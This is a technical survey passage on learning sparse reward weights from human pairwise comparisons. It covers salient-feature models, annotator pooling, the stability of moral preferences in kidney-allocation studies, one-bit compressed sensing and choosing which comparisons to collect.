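A sparse θ and a low-dimensional θ are both fixed lists of weights that a person applies to every comparison. Critics of sparsity argue either that the list is too long to count as sparse or that no fixed list exists because the weights change with the pair, the person or the day.

### Many values, and values that nobody can leave out

In *Complexity of value*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no short program or formula can state what people want. His thesis concerns an AI system that must act well without observing humans again after its designers finish it. His main illustration is the philosopher William Frankena's list of 18 groups of things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom and novelty. These values are hard to reduce to one another. For example, if freedom mattered only because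 it makes people happy, the ideal future would be a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness.

The thesis is that human values contain many independent facts, that no simple principle generates those facts, and that losing a few of them can destroy most of the value. To support the second claim, Yudkowsky points out that most 1,000-byte strings cannot be compressed much. This is true, but it supports the claim only if values resemble a random string, and evolution and culture do not produce values at random.

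The first two claims are about the length of a description, not the number of nonzero weights. If all 18 of Frankena's groups were single features among 2,048, θ would be very sparse. Even a 1,000-byte description could be a sparse list. Naming one of 2,048 features takes 11 bits and a reasonably precise weight takes 16, so 1,000 bytes can hold about 300 features and their weights, and the other 85% of the weights could be zero. Learning those 8,000 bits would take at least 22,000 comparisons if 84% of replies are right. Public datasets are larger than that, so learning this much isn't hopeless. But 1,000 bytes is only Yudkowsky's illustration, and the real number could be far higher.

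The third claim, fragility, is the more serious one for reward learning. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI system with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. For example, it might understand everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. Consciousness here is a value that multiplies the others, not a feature with a small weight. In a linear model, leaving out one of 20 equally important features loses a twentieth of the total, whereas a life without consciousness loses everything. This is a problem for any θ, sparse or dense. A feature with a small weight becomes important mainly when training pushes the feature to an extreme.

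Consciousness would also be hard to learn from comparisons, because people rarely compare a conscious life with an unconscious one, and a feature cancels out when it is the same in both options. Yudkowsky raises the same worry about labelled data, which may leave some of the 1,000 bytes ambiguous.

The best reply is that a model can learn something nobody can write down. Yudkowsky compares specifying worthwhile happiness to writing a formal rule for recognising cats in pictures. Nobody can write that rule by hand, but neural networks learned to recognise cats from labelled pictures. Reward models also inherit concepts such as friendship and freedom from the language models they start from. This answers the claim about length, but it doesn't help with values that never vary in the data.

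### When the pair decides which features count

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose that people judge each pair on the features that stand out in it and ignore the rest. If S(a, b) is the set of features that stand out between items a and b, then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_{j \in S(a,b)} \theta_j x_j}}$$

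This is the Bradley–Terry formula with some entries of x set to zero. Bower and Balzano use a top-t rule, which keeps the t features on which the two items differ most. They assume that someone who could consider all the items at once would use every feature, so there is still one true ranking.

Pairwise choices can nevertheless go round in a circle. The scores and weights below are illustrative.

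| Feature | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Detail | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Warmth | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reward from all three | | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Suppose people judge each pair only by the feature with the largest difference. A and B differ most in accuracy, where A leads by 4, so the difference in reward is 2.0 and A wins 88% of the time. B and C differ most in detail, and B wins 83% of the time. C and A differ most in warmth, and C wins 69% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle.

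No fixed scores can produce this cycle, whether they come from a θ that uses all the features or from a neural network. The reward differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Cycles are therefore evidence against any fixed scores, whether the weights are sparse or dense.

Salience makes θ harder to recover but not impossible. An analyst who knows which features count in each pair can set the others to zero and run ordinary logistic regression, with an ℓ1 penalty if θ is sparse, but will need more comparisons. Bower and Balzano prove that about d log d comparisons are enough for a fixed level of error under favourable conditions. Their guarantee requires about d² log d if every comparison depends on one feature and each feature gets an equal share of the comparisons. The analyst also has to know the rule that selects the features. Under the top-t rule,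 the selection depends on units, since measuring length in characters instead of words would make length stand out more often.

Bower and Balzano tested the salient feature model on judgments of how compact US legislative districts look. The data came from Kaufman, King and Komisarchik, who suspected that people use different features for different pairs. Each district had 27 features. Bower and Balzano trained on 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs, then compared the resulting ranking with people's rankings of larger sets of districts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The salient feature model beat Bradley–Terry on six of seven test sets, with an average of 0.35 against 0.21. A neural network that gives each district one fixed score averaged 0.28, so about half of the improvement can be achieved without changing features between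 pairs.

The same data contain no cycles. In all 48 sets of three districts where most people chose the first over the second and the second over the third, most also chose the first over the third. Bradley–Terry also implies a stricter condition, that the first district should beat the third at least as often as it beats the second and at least as often as the second beats the third. This condition failed in 17 of the 48 sets. In one, district A beat B 100% of the time and B beat C 67% of the time, but A beat C only 70% of the time. Each pair had about 55 judgments on average, so chance could explain some of the smaller violations, but it could hardly explain a drop from 100% to 70%.

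On a second dataset, the salient feature model had no advantage over Bradley–Terry. People judged which of two pictured shoes was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable, and the two models scored within two percentage points of each other on all eight tests. Salience may have mattered little here because the question already specified which quality to judge. Both datasets also concern perception, and what people notice when judging a shape may differ from what they notice when choosing between two answers.

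Context seems to change how strongly people favour one item over another. But in these data, it didn't change the order enough to produce a cycle, and a fixed θ could still rank the items roughly correctly.

### Sparse people in a dense crowd

Sparsity can also disappear when a company combines many people's choices. Suppose 200 annotators each care about 5 features, picked at random from 1,000. The chance that all 200 ignore a particular feature is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 630 of the features matter to at least one annotator.

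A single Bradley–Terry model fit to all the annotators' choices would describe none of the annotators. If the nonzero weights are all equal and the feature differences follow independent normal distributions, the fitted θ points along the average of the 200 weight vectors. That average is about 84 degrees from a typical annotator's own θ and predicts the annotator's error-free choices only 53% of the time. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the fit is already the best single θ for the group.

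Pooling comparisons can hide strong preferences, even with only three people. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives the three answers equal scores and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair, although nobody is indifferent between any two.

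*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews extensions that account for dependence between choices made by the same person, which the standard models treat as independent. In its running example, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities as places to spend a semester. A single model fitted to their choices ranked Barcelona slightly above St. Gallen, although 144 students preferred St. Gallen and 134 preferred Barcelona, with 25 undecided. The gap in the fit and the gap in the counts are both small enough to be chance, and the majority choices across all six universities form a consistent ranking.

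In *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons*, Tatli, Chen and Vinayak study whether the spread of preferences in a crowd can be recovered when each person answers a single comparison without error. They use the ideal-point model, in which people prefer the item closer to their ideal. The spread can be recovered if items vary along one dimension, but generally not if they vary along two or more, even with unlimited people. In two dimensions, each pair of items shows only what share of the crowd is on either side of a line. Ten items provide 45 pairs and at most 46 independent equations, but the lines divide the plane into about 900 regions where people might be. Assuming that most regions are empty doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Tatli and colleagues propose assuming that neighbouring regions contain similar numbers of people, and the conference version, *Learning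 Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, gives a condition under which the spread can be recovered.

The reply to the pooling argument is that annotators share features rather than picking them at random. If the 200 people each chose 5 features from the same 20, the pooled θ would have at most 20 nonzero weights out of 1,000 and would predict a typical person's error-free choices 67% of the time instead of 53%. Among real annotators, Movva and colleagues found a preference for direct answers and structured formatting in every collection they studied, although other preferences changed sign between collections.

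Studies of moral choices support the same conclusion. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in five features, such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The researchers fitted a linear model to each participant and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two people's models agreed on 78% of pairs on average, and the least similar two agreed on 53%. Two models of the same person, fitted to different sessions, agreed on 83%, which is probably too low because each session provides only about 60 choices. Even so, the participants clearly had a lot in common, at least when researchers had chosen the five features.

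### Answers that change from one day to the next

Compressed sensing assumes that θ stays fixed across measurements. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's choices are that stable. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features varied to make them harder to recognise. The analysis included 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

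Stability was the share of times a person made their own more common choice, so it could not fall below 50%. It was at least 99% for the three easy pairs in the second study, where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. On one controversial pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency.

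In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight features and up to five sessions. They analysed the 404 people who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

Changes of this kind fit the Bradley–Terry model well if they are random and happen mostly on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues found this pattern on the controversial pairs, where people's answers were more stable when their fitted weights put the patients further apart (rank correlation 0.54). A stability of about 87% on pairs chosen for their difficulty is also no worse than the 84% of correct replies inferred earlier from agreement between annotators. The error term ε already allows for that much inconsistency, though it means more comparisons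 are needed.

A change in θ itself is a bigger problem, because a fit to all the sessions averages over several weight vectors. Keswani and colleagues found some evidence of this in the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable. They trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. In three of four tests, the model's errors increased with the number of questions answered since training. Across all participants, however, the agreement between a person's models declined only slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

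They also found that people whose fitted models spread importance over many features changed their answers more often. The 147 most stable people began with simpler models and relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The preferences of consistent participants therefore look the most sparse, but some of this may come from the fitting. With 60 choices per session, the weights fitted to an erratic person are largely noise spread over all eight features, so even someone who answered at random would appear to weigh all of them.

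Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people's models became simpler. Participants may have tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most, or they may have worked out what they really thought. Choices alone can't settle which is right, but an analyst should prefer the earlier, denser weights if participants were tired and the later, sparser ones if they had made up their minds.

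### Thresholds and exceptions

A person can consistently follow a rule that no list of weights can express. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two loses a parent. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought the danger increased. A linear model cannot represent these rules because it gives every extra dependent the same weight, and likewise every extra year.

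Some weights also depended on other features. Two participants said that dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways. While explaining their reasons, four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant.

The interviews also contain evidence for sparsity. Almost everyone mentioned age unprompted, and most people dismissed the number of hours a patient could work. When a choice was hard, eight of the 20 based their decision on a single prominent feature, often after ruling out the others. But each pair had only six features, so the interviews can't show how many features people would use if they had thousands.

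Non-linear rules may matter less for predicting choices than for explaining them. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that can learn thresholds. It transforms each feature with a curve fitted to the individual, then adds up the results. They compared it with ordinary logistic regression on 55 participants from the studies by Boerstler and colleagues, and on five simulated people who followed rules like those in the interviews. The table shows the share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

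| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Model with learned curves (probabilistic version) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

For real people, the curves improved accuracy by a percentage point at most. A straight line usually predicts the right choice even when the true rule is a threshold, because both favour the patient with more dependents. The two disagree mainly on close calls, where people are inconsistent. But the linear model can misrepresent what someone values. For one participant, the learned curves showed that going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and that years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression revealed neither rule, though it was nearly as accurate as the curves (76% compared with 78%).

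Analysts can also keep the linear model and add features such as "has any dependents" and "has waited at least five years". They can add the product of two features as well, which lets the effect of one depend on the other. These additions make the list of candidate features much longer, but sparse methods are designed for long lists. For example, the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B have about 2.1 million pairwise products. If 92 features still mattered in the enlarged list, k log(d/k) would rise from 285 to only about 920.

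However, the extra features make the restricted eigenvalue condition harder to satisfy because many of them are correlated, such as years of waiting and "has waited at least five years". Whether a rule is sparse also depends on which features are in the list. A sharp threshold at five years needs only one nonzero weight if the list includes that threshold, but approximating it with powers of waiting time takes many terms.

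## Whether human comparisons are adequate measurements

Even if a person's θ is sparse over the right list of features, the pairs they compare may not reveal it. The strongest theorems in one-bit compressed sensing assume that the entries of each x are independent and normally distributed. But many feature differences between real answers are zero, some can take only two or three values, and features such as length and detail tend to rise and fall together. Some departures from the assumptions only raise the number of comparisons needed by a constant factor, while others make parts of θ impossible to recover however many comparisons a company collects.

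### Different weights, identical replies

Plan and Vershynin's recovery theorem holds for any measurements that favour no direction, but an example in the same paper shows that recovery can fail for ordinary measurements x whose entries are all +1 or −1. Suppose two people have the weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). The second feature can change the total by at most 0.5, which is never enough to overturn the first, so without errors they answer every question identically and no number of questions can tell them apart. Exact totals would distinguish them, because x = (1, 1) gives 1 for one person and 1.5 for the other. Ordinary compressed sensing works well with ±1 entries, so the failure comes from keeping only the sign.

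*One-Bit Compressed Sensing with Non-Gaussian Measurements* (Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues, 2012) gives a starker pair of weights, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Of two people with these weights, one likes the second feature and the other dislikes it. Their weight vectors are 53 degrees apart, but their replies never differ.

Ai and colleagues then prove that such failures can occur only when one weight dominates the rest. Their bound on the squared error has two parts. One shrinks as measurements accumulate, as it does for normally distributed x. The other depends on θ scaled to length one. It grows with the largest weight, and more measurements do not reduce it. With 92 equal weights the largest is 0.10, but with a single dominant weight it is close to 1.

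So the extreme sparsity that in theory makes recovery possible from few comparisons also makes it least reliable with measurements of this kind. Real preferences may fall in the middle. If we treat the effects that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment as rough stand-ins for weights, the largest is about 0.5 on this scale. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so we can't say how much error that would cause.

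Yes-or-no features work somewhat better than ±1 entries because two answers can tie on a feature, making the difference −1, 0 or 1. When two answers tie on the first feature but differ on the second, the person's choice shows whether they like or dislike the second. This separates (1, 0.5) from (1, 0) and (1, −0.5), but not from (1, 0.3). The table lists every kind of pair, treating pairs that differ only in order as the same, with the chance of choosing the first answer under the Bradley–Terry model.

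| Difference on first feature | Difference on second feature | Reward difference, weights (1, 0.5) | Chance | Reward difference, weights (1, 0.3) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.7 | 67% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.3 | 57% |

All eight reward differences are positive, so two people who never erred would agree on every pair. Features with more levels can reveal a difference between them. If one answer leads by 1 on the first feature and trails by 3 on the second, the reward difference is −0.5 for one person and 0.1 for the other, so they choose differently. Counts such as length therefore make it easier to tell the two people apart than features that are either present or absent.

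### How human error reveals size

The percentages in the table differ even though the signs are the same. On pairs that tie on the first feature, one person picks the answer with the second feature 62% of the time and the other 57%. With enough replies, an analyst can estimate the size of the weight from this frequency, so human error makes it possible to recover the relative sizes of the weights as well as their overall scale.

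Errors in the replies can help even a method that ignores the error formula. The method that Ai and colleagues analyse looks for the vector of length one that agrees best with the replies, counting agreement more when the predicted difference is large. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.5), scaled to length one, and the comparison vectors have ±1 entries. The method converges on (1, 0), which is 27 degrees off, if the replies are error-free, but ends up about 2 degrees off if they contain Bradley–Terry errors. A maximum-likelihood fit with the correct formula would remove the remaining 2 degrees.

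Engineers get a similar effect on purpose by adding a known random offset, or dither, before taking each sign:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}(\theta \cdot x + b)$$

The offset b shifts the cutting surface away from the origin. With ±1 entries in two dimensions, only two cutting lines through the origin are possible, but offsets allow any number of lines parallel to them. Dirksen and Mendelson (2018), in *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing*, prove that uniformly distributed offsets restore recovery for a wide range of measurements, including some with very frequent extreme values. The number of measurements needed is still proportional to k log(d/k), though it rises faster as the required accuracy increases.

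Offsets also reveal the length of θ, which signs alone can't. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (Knudson, Saab and Ward, 2016) shows that a single fixed offset is enough if x is normally distributed. θ·x is then also normal, with a standard deviation equal to the length of θ. If 84% of the values of θ·x fall below a threshold of 1, the length is 1, and if only 69% do, it is 2. The paper's other method treats the offset as one more feature whose weight is known to be 1, recovers the direction of the weight vector that includes it, and uses the known weight to set the scale.

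Human error enters the formula in the same place as b, but the analyst doesn't know its value for any given reply, so it is a much less efficient dither. The next table shows roughly how many replies it takes to tell a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.3, with a 5% chance of a mistake, using pairs that tie on every other feature.

| Replies | Known offset | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | none | impossible |
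| Error-free | random, between −1 and 1 | 22 |
| Error-free | −0.4 | 1 |
| Bradley–Terry | none | 1,100 |
| Bradley–Terry | −0.4 | 1,100 |

Nobody can add a known amount to how much someone likes an answer. Knudson and colleagues make the same point about classification problems, where the sign arises naturally and the analyst doesn't control it. The nearest equivalent would be to ask people whether they would still choose an answer if it cost ten cents more. The price then becomes an extra feature, and the other weights come out in cents. But the last two rows show that this would hardly reduce the number of replies needed if people still made Bradley–Terry errors.

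### When errors do not follow the curve

An analyst can infer the size of a weight from people's errors only if errors become rarer as the reward difference grows. If people clicked the wrong button on a fixed 16% of pairs, the favoured answer would win 84% of tied pairs whether the weight was 0.5 or 0.3, so the frequencies could not distinguish the two weights. Human errors depend on the pair, since people agree more often on easy pairs than on hard ones. But to convert a frequency into a weight, the analyst has to know exactly how the error rate changes with the reward difference.

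A little carelessness can distort the estimated weights. Suppose the true weights of two features are 4 and 2, and people answer 10% of questions by picking a side at random. In pairs that differ on only one of these features, people then choose the favored option 93% and 84% of the time, respectively. A logistic model converts these frequencies to weights of 2.6 and 1.7, so the second feature appears to matter 63% as much as the first instead of 50%. The distortion is much smaller when the weights are small. For true weights of 1 and 0.5, the apparent ratio is 51%.

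Errors that depend on the feature being judged are harder to correct. Anyone can see which of two answers is longer, but checking which is more accurate takes effort and knowledge. If people judge accuracy with twice as much error, their choices on pairs that differ only in accuracy will look like those of someone who cares half as much about it. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimated weight more precise, but it would still be wrong. The weights would have the right signs, since a majority would still favour the more accurate answer, but their sizes would reflect both what people value and what they can easily see.

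Win rates are also ambiguous when each reply comes from a different person, because a 62% win rate can mean either that people disagree or that they all share a mild preference. Distinguishing the two requires asking the same people more than once, as the kidney-allocation studies did.

### Features that move together

Errors can't help at all when two features always change together, like length and bulleted lines in the earlier example. Suppose longer answers are always more detailed and, after rescaling, the difference in length equals the difference in detail in every pair. Weights of 1 on detail and 0 on length then give the same choice probabilities as the reverse, as 0.5 on each, or as 3 on detail and −2 on length. The restricted eigenvalue condition fails because a vector with 1 on length and −1 on detail involves only two features but gives a difference of zero for every pair.

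An ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, rules out only one of the four combinations. The penalty is 5 for the weights 3 and −2, but 1 for each of the other three. Which of those three the software returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which it updates the weights. The result can also depend on the units. If the analyst measures length in words instead of tens of words, the same effect needs a tenth of the weight, so the penalty favours length over detail, whatever the person values.

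Correlations in real data are usually imperfect, so the weights of correlated features can be separated with enough comparisons. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.95 and follow a joint normal distribution, the longer answer is the less detailed one in about 10% of pairs. Those pairs provide most of the information about how the two weights differ. Measuring that difference takes about 20 times as many comparisons as it would if the features were uncorrelated. The unit vector that gives length and detail equal and opposite weights has an average squared prediction of 0.05, while the restricted eigenvalue condition requires at least 0.5.

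A feature can also enter the model as a proxy for several others. Suppose a person values warmth and detail equally and is indifferent to length. Warmth and detail are uncorrelated, but length has a correlation of 0.6 with each. In linear regression, where the argument is simplest, the penalty β shrinks the weights on warmth and detail by β each, so the unexplained part of the reward is β times their sum. Length has an association of 0.6β + 0.6β = 1.2β with this remainder. This exceeds the threshold of β, so length receives a nonzero weight.

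Unlimited data doesn't remove this mistake. Reducing β shrinks the false weight, so it barely harms predictions, but length still gets a nonzero weight. Logistic regression has the same weakness. This is a particular concern when reading a sparse θ as a description of what people value, because length, fluency and formatting plausibly correlate with many qualities people care about.

### What a fit recovers when the model is false

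The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong. Fitting it then finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, which depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If a company compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If it never compares C with A, the fit matches the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The company can't detect this error from the data it collected.

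If the winning and losing answers to a prompt are statistically independent, the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Pukdee and colleagues suggest using this independence as a diagnostic. For example, if someone produces each winning answer by editing the losing one, the two are far from independent, and the model is suspect.

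They also simulated what happens when the Bradley–Terry model is false. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no rewards could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting rewards unchanged. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about as close to the best-fitting rewards as they were with unaltered data. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data. More comparisons improve the estimate of the best-fitting rewards, but they don't remove the prediction error caused by using the wrong model.

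The best-fitting θ need not be sparse, even if people judge by only a few qualities. If they care about one quality that is missing from the feature list, the fit will spread its weight over every listed feature that correlates with it. A dense θ is therefore weak evidence that preferences are dense.

### Margin and connectivity

How many comparisons a fit needs depends on the pairs as well as on the number of features. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to two quantities. The margin is the true difference in reward between two answers. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the distinctions that matter later, when someone uses the reward model. For linear rewards it has an exact definition:

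$$\lambda = \min_{w} \frac{\text{average of } (w \cdot x)^2 \text{ over the training pairs}}{\text{average of } (w \cdot x)^2 \text{ over the test pairs}}$$

If the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, λ is 1. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.95 in training and none in the test, λ is 0.05, and if they are inseparable in training but not in the test, λ is 0. A correlation that persists in the test does not hurt prediction, because predicting well does not require separating the effects of the two features. But a chatbot that learns to write long answers with little detail will break the correlation.

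Margin and connectivity matter because a fit ranks two answers correctly whenever its error in their reward difference is smaller than the margin. For any threshold t, Pukdee and colleagues prove that

$$\text{accuracy} \ge P(\text{margin} \ge t) - \frac{D\,C_n}{t^2\,\lambda}$$

Here D is a constant, and C_n measures how easily the model can fit noise. For linear rewards, C_n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving λ therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee, and halving the margins multiplies it by 16. These are worst-case figures, and the number actually needed is probably lower.

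The restricted eigenvalue condition is similar to connectivity, but it takes the worst case only over weight vectors concentrated on a few features, rather than over all weight vectors. The same data can therefore be adequate for finding a sparse θ but inadequate for finding a dense one. This is the best reason to hope that sparse methods will tolerate imperfect comparisons, but it doesn't help when the inseparable features form a small group, as length and detail do.

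In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the true rewards evenly without changing their order, which raised accuracy, especially when comparisons were few. They also changed how often the losing answer was a very good or a very bad one. Either extreme sharply reduced connectivity. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

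They also measured both quantities on real data. For each of four public collections, they trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs, using the internal activations of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four rewards on pairs from one of the collections, UltraFeedback, relabelled by a strong existing reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
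|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused collections have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, which fits the theory. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest margins, and UltraFeedback does well on both. But four collections are too few to establish a pattern. In PKU-SafeRLHF, at least one direction varies about 12,000 times less among the training pairs than among the test pairs. Even UltraFeedback's connectivity is far below 1 on its own test set, probably in part because 10,000 pairs give a poor estimate of the weakest of thousands of directions. A dense θ would be hard to recover from any of these collections, even though all four are good enough to predict most choices.

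### Pairs that come from best-of-N sampling

Companies often construct the pairs of answers to be compared. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a judge picks the best. The company then pairs the winner with either a random one of the other answers or the worst one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that pairs made either way generally do not follow the Bradley–Terry form, because the winner and the loser come from the same set of N answers.

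If the judge never errs, the better answer wins every time, so such data also lack the win frequencies that would show how much better it is. A fit can always improve by making all the reward differences larger. To obtain a definite solution, the paper considers a variant in which the losing answer is an independent draw from the language model. The fitted rewards then put all answers in the right order, but the spacing between them depends on N and on the language model's typical output. When no single answer is common, the rewards of an answer that beats 90% of the model's output and one that beats 45% differ by (N − 1) × log 2. This is 2.1 for N = 4 and 10.4 for N = 16, although the judge's values are the same in both cases.

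This creates a problem for sparse recovery even if the judge's true reward is a sparse weighted sum of features, because the learned reward is then a curved function of that sum. A linear fit may still find roughly the right direction, but it doesn't measure how strongly the judge cares.

A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity. As N grows, nearly every comparison involves one of the few best answers, so the data contain little information about how mediocre answers compare with each other. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points, but with few comparisons the larger N did better. On real prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, though N = 2 required half as many generated answers. A small N therefore saved computation on these prompts but never gave higher accuracy. These experiments used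 a reward model as the judge, and human judges would add errors of their own.

The mix of candidate answers also matters. The margin between two answers grows faster with N if the language model often produces answers that fall between them in quality. Accuracy rose when the researchers made lower-scoring answers more common in a safety dataset, and fell substantially when they made high-scoring answers more common. The useful distinctions for safety are between harmful and acceptable answers, and a pool of excellent answers contains few of either.

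### Choosing which questions to ask

If some pairs are more informative than others, an analyst can save effort by selecting them. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, study this for the ideal-point model. If u is a person's perfect item, their choice between items at p and q is

$$y = \operatorname{sign}(a \cdot u - \tau), \qquad a = p - q, \qquad \tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert p\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2\right)$$

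The offset τ is known and varies from pair to pair, so it acts as dither and the analyst can recover all of u, including its length. But this requires a suitable spread of items. If the items are all close to the origin, every cut passes near the origin and gives little information about the length of u, while if they are too spread out, most cuts miss the region where u could be.

Suppose u lies within a distance R of the origin, and the analyst wants to find it to within ε. Massimino and Davenport prove that dR/ε error-free comparisons are enough, up to logarithmic factors and constants, and that no fixed set of fewer than 0.74 dR/ε questions can guarantee this accuracy for everyone. For ε = R/10, this minimum is about 74 comparisons with 10 features and 7,400 with 1,000. The method doesn't assume sparsity, so one person could answer enough questions only if the items vary along few dimensions.

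Adapting the questions to earlier replies reduces the error much faster than using a fixed set. The analyst starts with a rough estimate of u, draws new items close to it, and uses them to halve the remaining uncertainty. Each halving takes the same number of comparisons, so the error falls exponentially as comparisons are added. Reaching an accuracy of R/1,000 takes 10 rounds, compared with 4 for R/10, and therefore 2.5 times as many comparisons, whereas a fixed set of questions would have to grow a hundredfold. Knudson and colleagues describe a scheme for sparse signals that achieves the same rate by adjusting the offset after each group of measurements.

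These rates depend on replies being correct. Suppose an analyst wants to measure one weight, known to lie between −1 and 1, and can add any offset to the question. With error-free replies, repeated halving finds the weight to within 0.1 after 4 replies and within 0.01 after 7. With Bradley–Terry errors and a feature difference of 1, the standard error can't fall below about 2/√n after n replies. A standard error of 0.1 then takes at least 400 replies, and 0.01 at least 40,000, even if every question is the best possible one. Adaptive questions move toward close calls, where people's choices are most random.

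An analyst could partly overcome this limit by exaggerating the features. Suppose two answers differ by 10 units instead of 1 on the feature of interest, and an equally large opposing difference keeps the choice close. The same error in judgment then matters a tenth as much. But the error may well grow, because people may find it harder to weigh an extremely warm, rambling answer against an extremely cold, concise one than to choose between two ordinary answers.

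Part of Massimino and Davenport's theory allows an adversary to reverse some of the replies. Their guarantee then includes an error proportional to the share reversed, and more comparisons don't reduce it. With the constants in the proof, the guarantee is informative only if fewer than about 0.2% of replies are wrong. In their simulations with 5 features and 1,000 pairs, however, the estimate deteriorated rapidly only after the adversary had reversed more than about 17% of replies, starting with the most clear-cut ones. That is close to the 16% of wrong replies inferred earlier for human annotators, but people make most of their mistakes on close calls, where mistakes do less damage.

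A less ambitious approach is to choose good questions in advance. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applies this to training language models. Given a large pool of prompts with candidate answers, its method calculates how often to ask people about each prompt so that their replies cover all the feature directions as evenly as possible. The calculation uses only the features, so it can be done before anyone answers.

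Their motivating example has three features and a pool of 1,000 questions, only one of which involves the second feature. Random selection would pick that question once in a thousand draws on average. In their analysis, the squared prediction error on the worst question would then be of order 3,000/n, compared with 9/n for the optimal design. They prove the general rate for the optimal design, d²/n with d features, when people rate each answer, and obtain similar results when people rank the answers. In their experiments, the method ranked answers more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

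The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. For the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B, d² is about 4.2 million, and the optimal design may involve up to 2.1 million different questions. Covering every direction evenly is also wasteful if θ is sparse, since most of the effort goes into features that don't matter. Avoiding this would require using early replies to find the relevant features and then adapting later questions to them.

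The design also ignores how predictable each reply is. It counts a pair as informative if the features differ a lot, even if everyone would choose the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with a reward difference of 4 provides about a fourteenth as much information about θ as an evenly matched pair with an equally large feature difference. An analyst needs some idea of θ to tell which pairs are evenly matched, so a small first round of comparisons would help even a largely fixed design.

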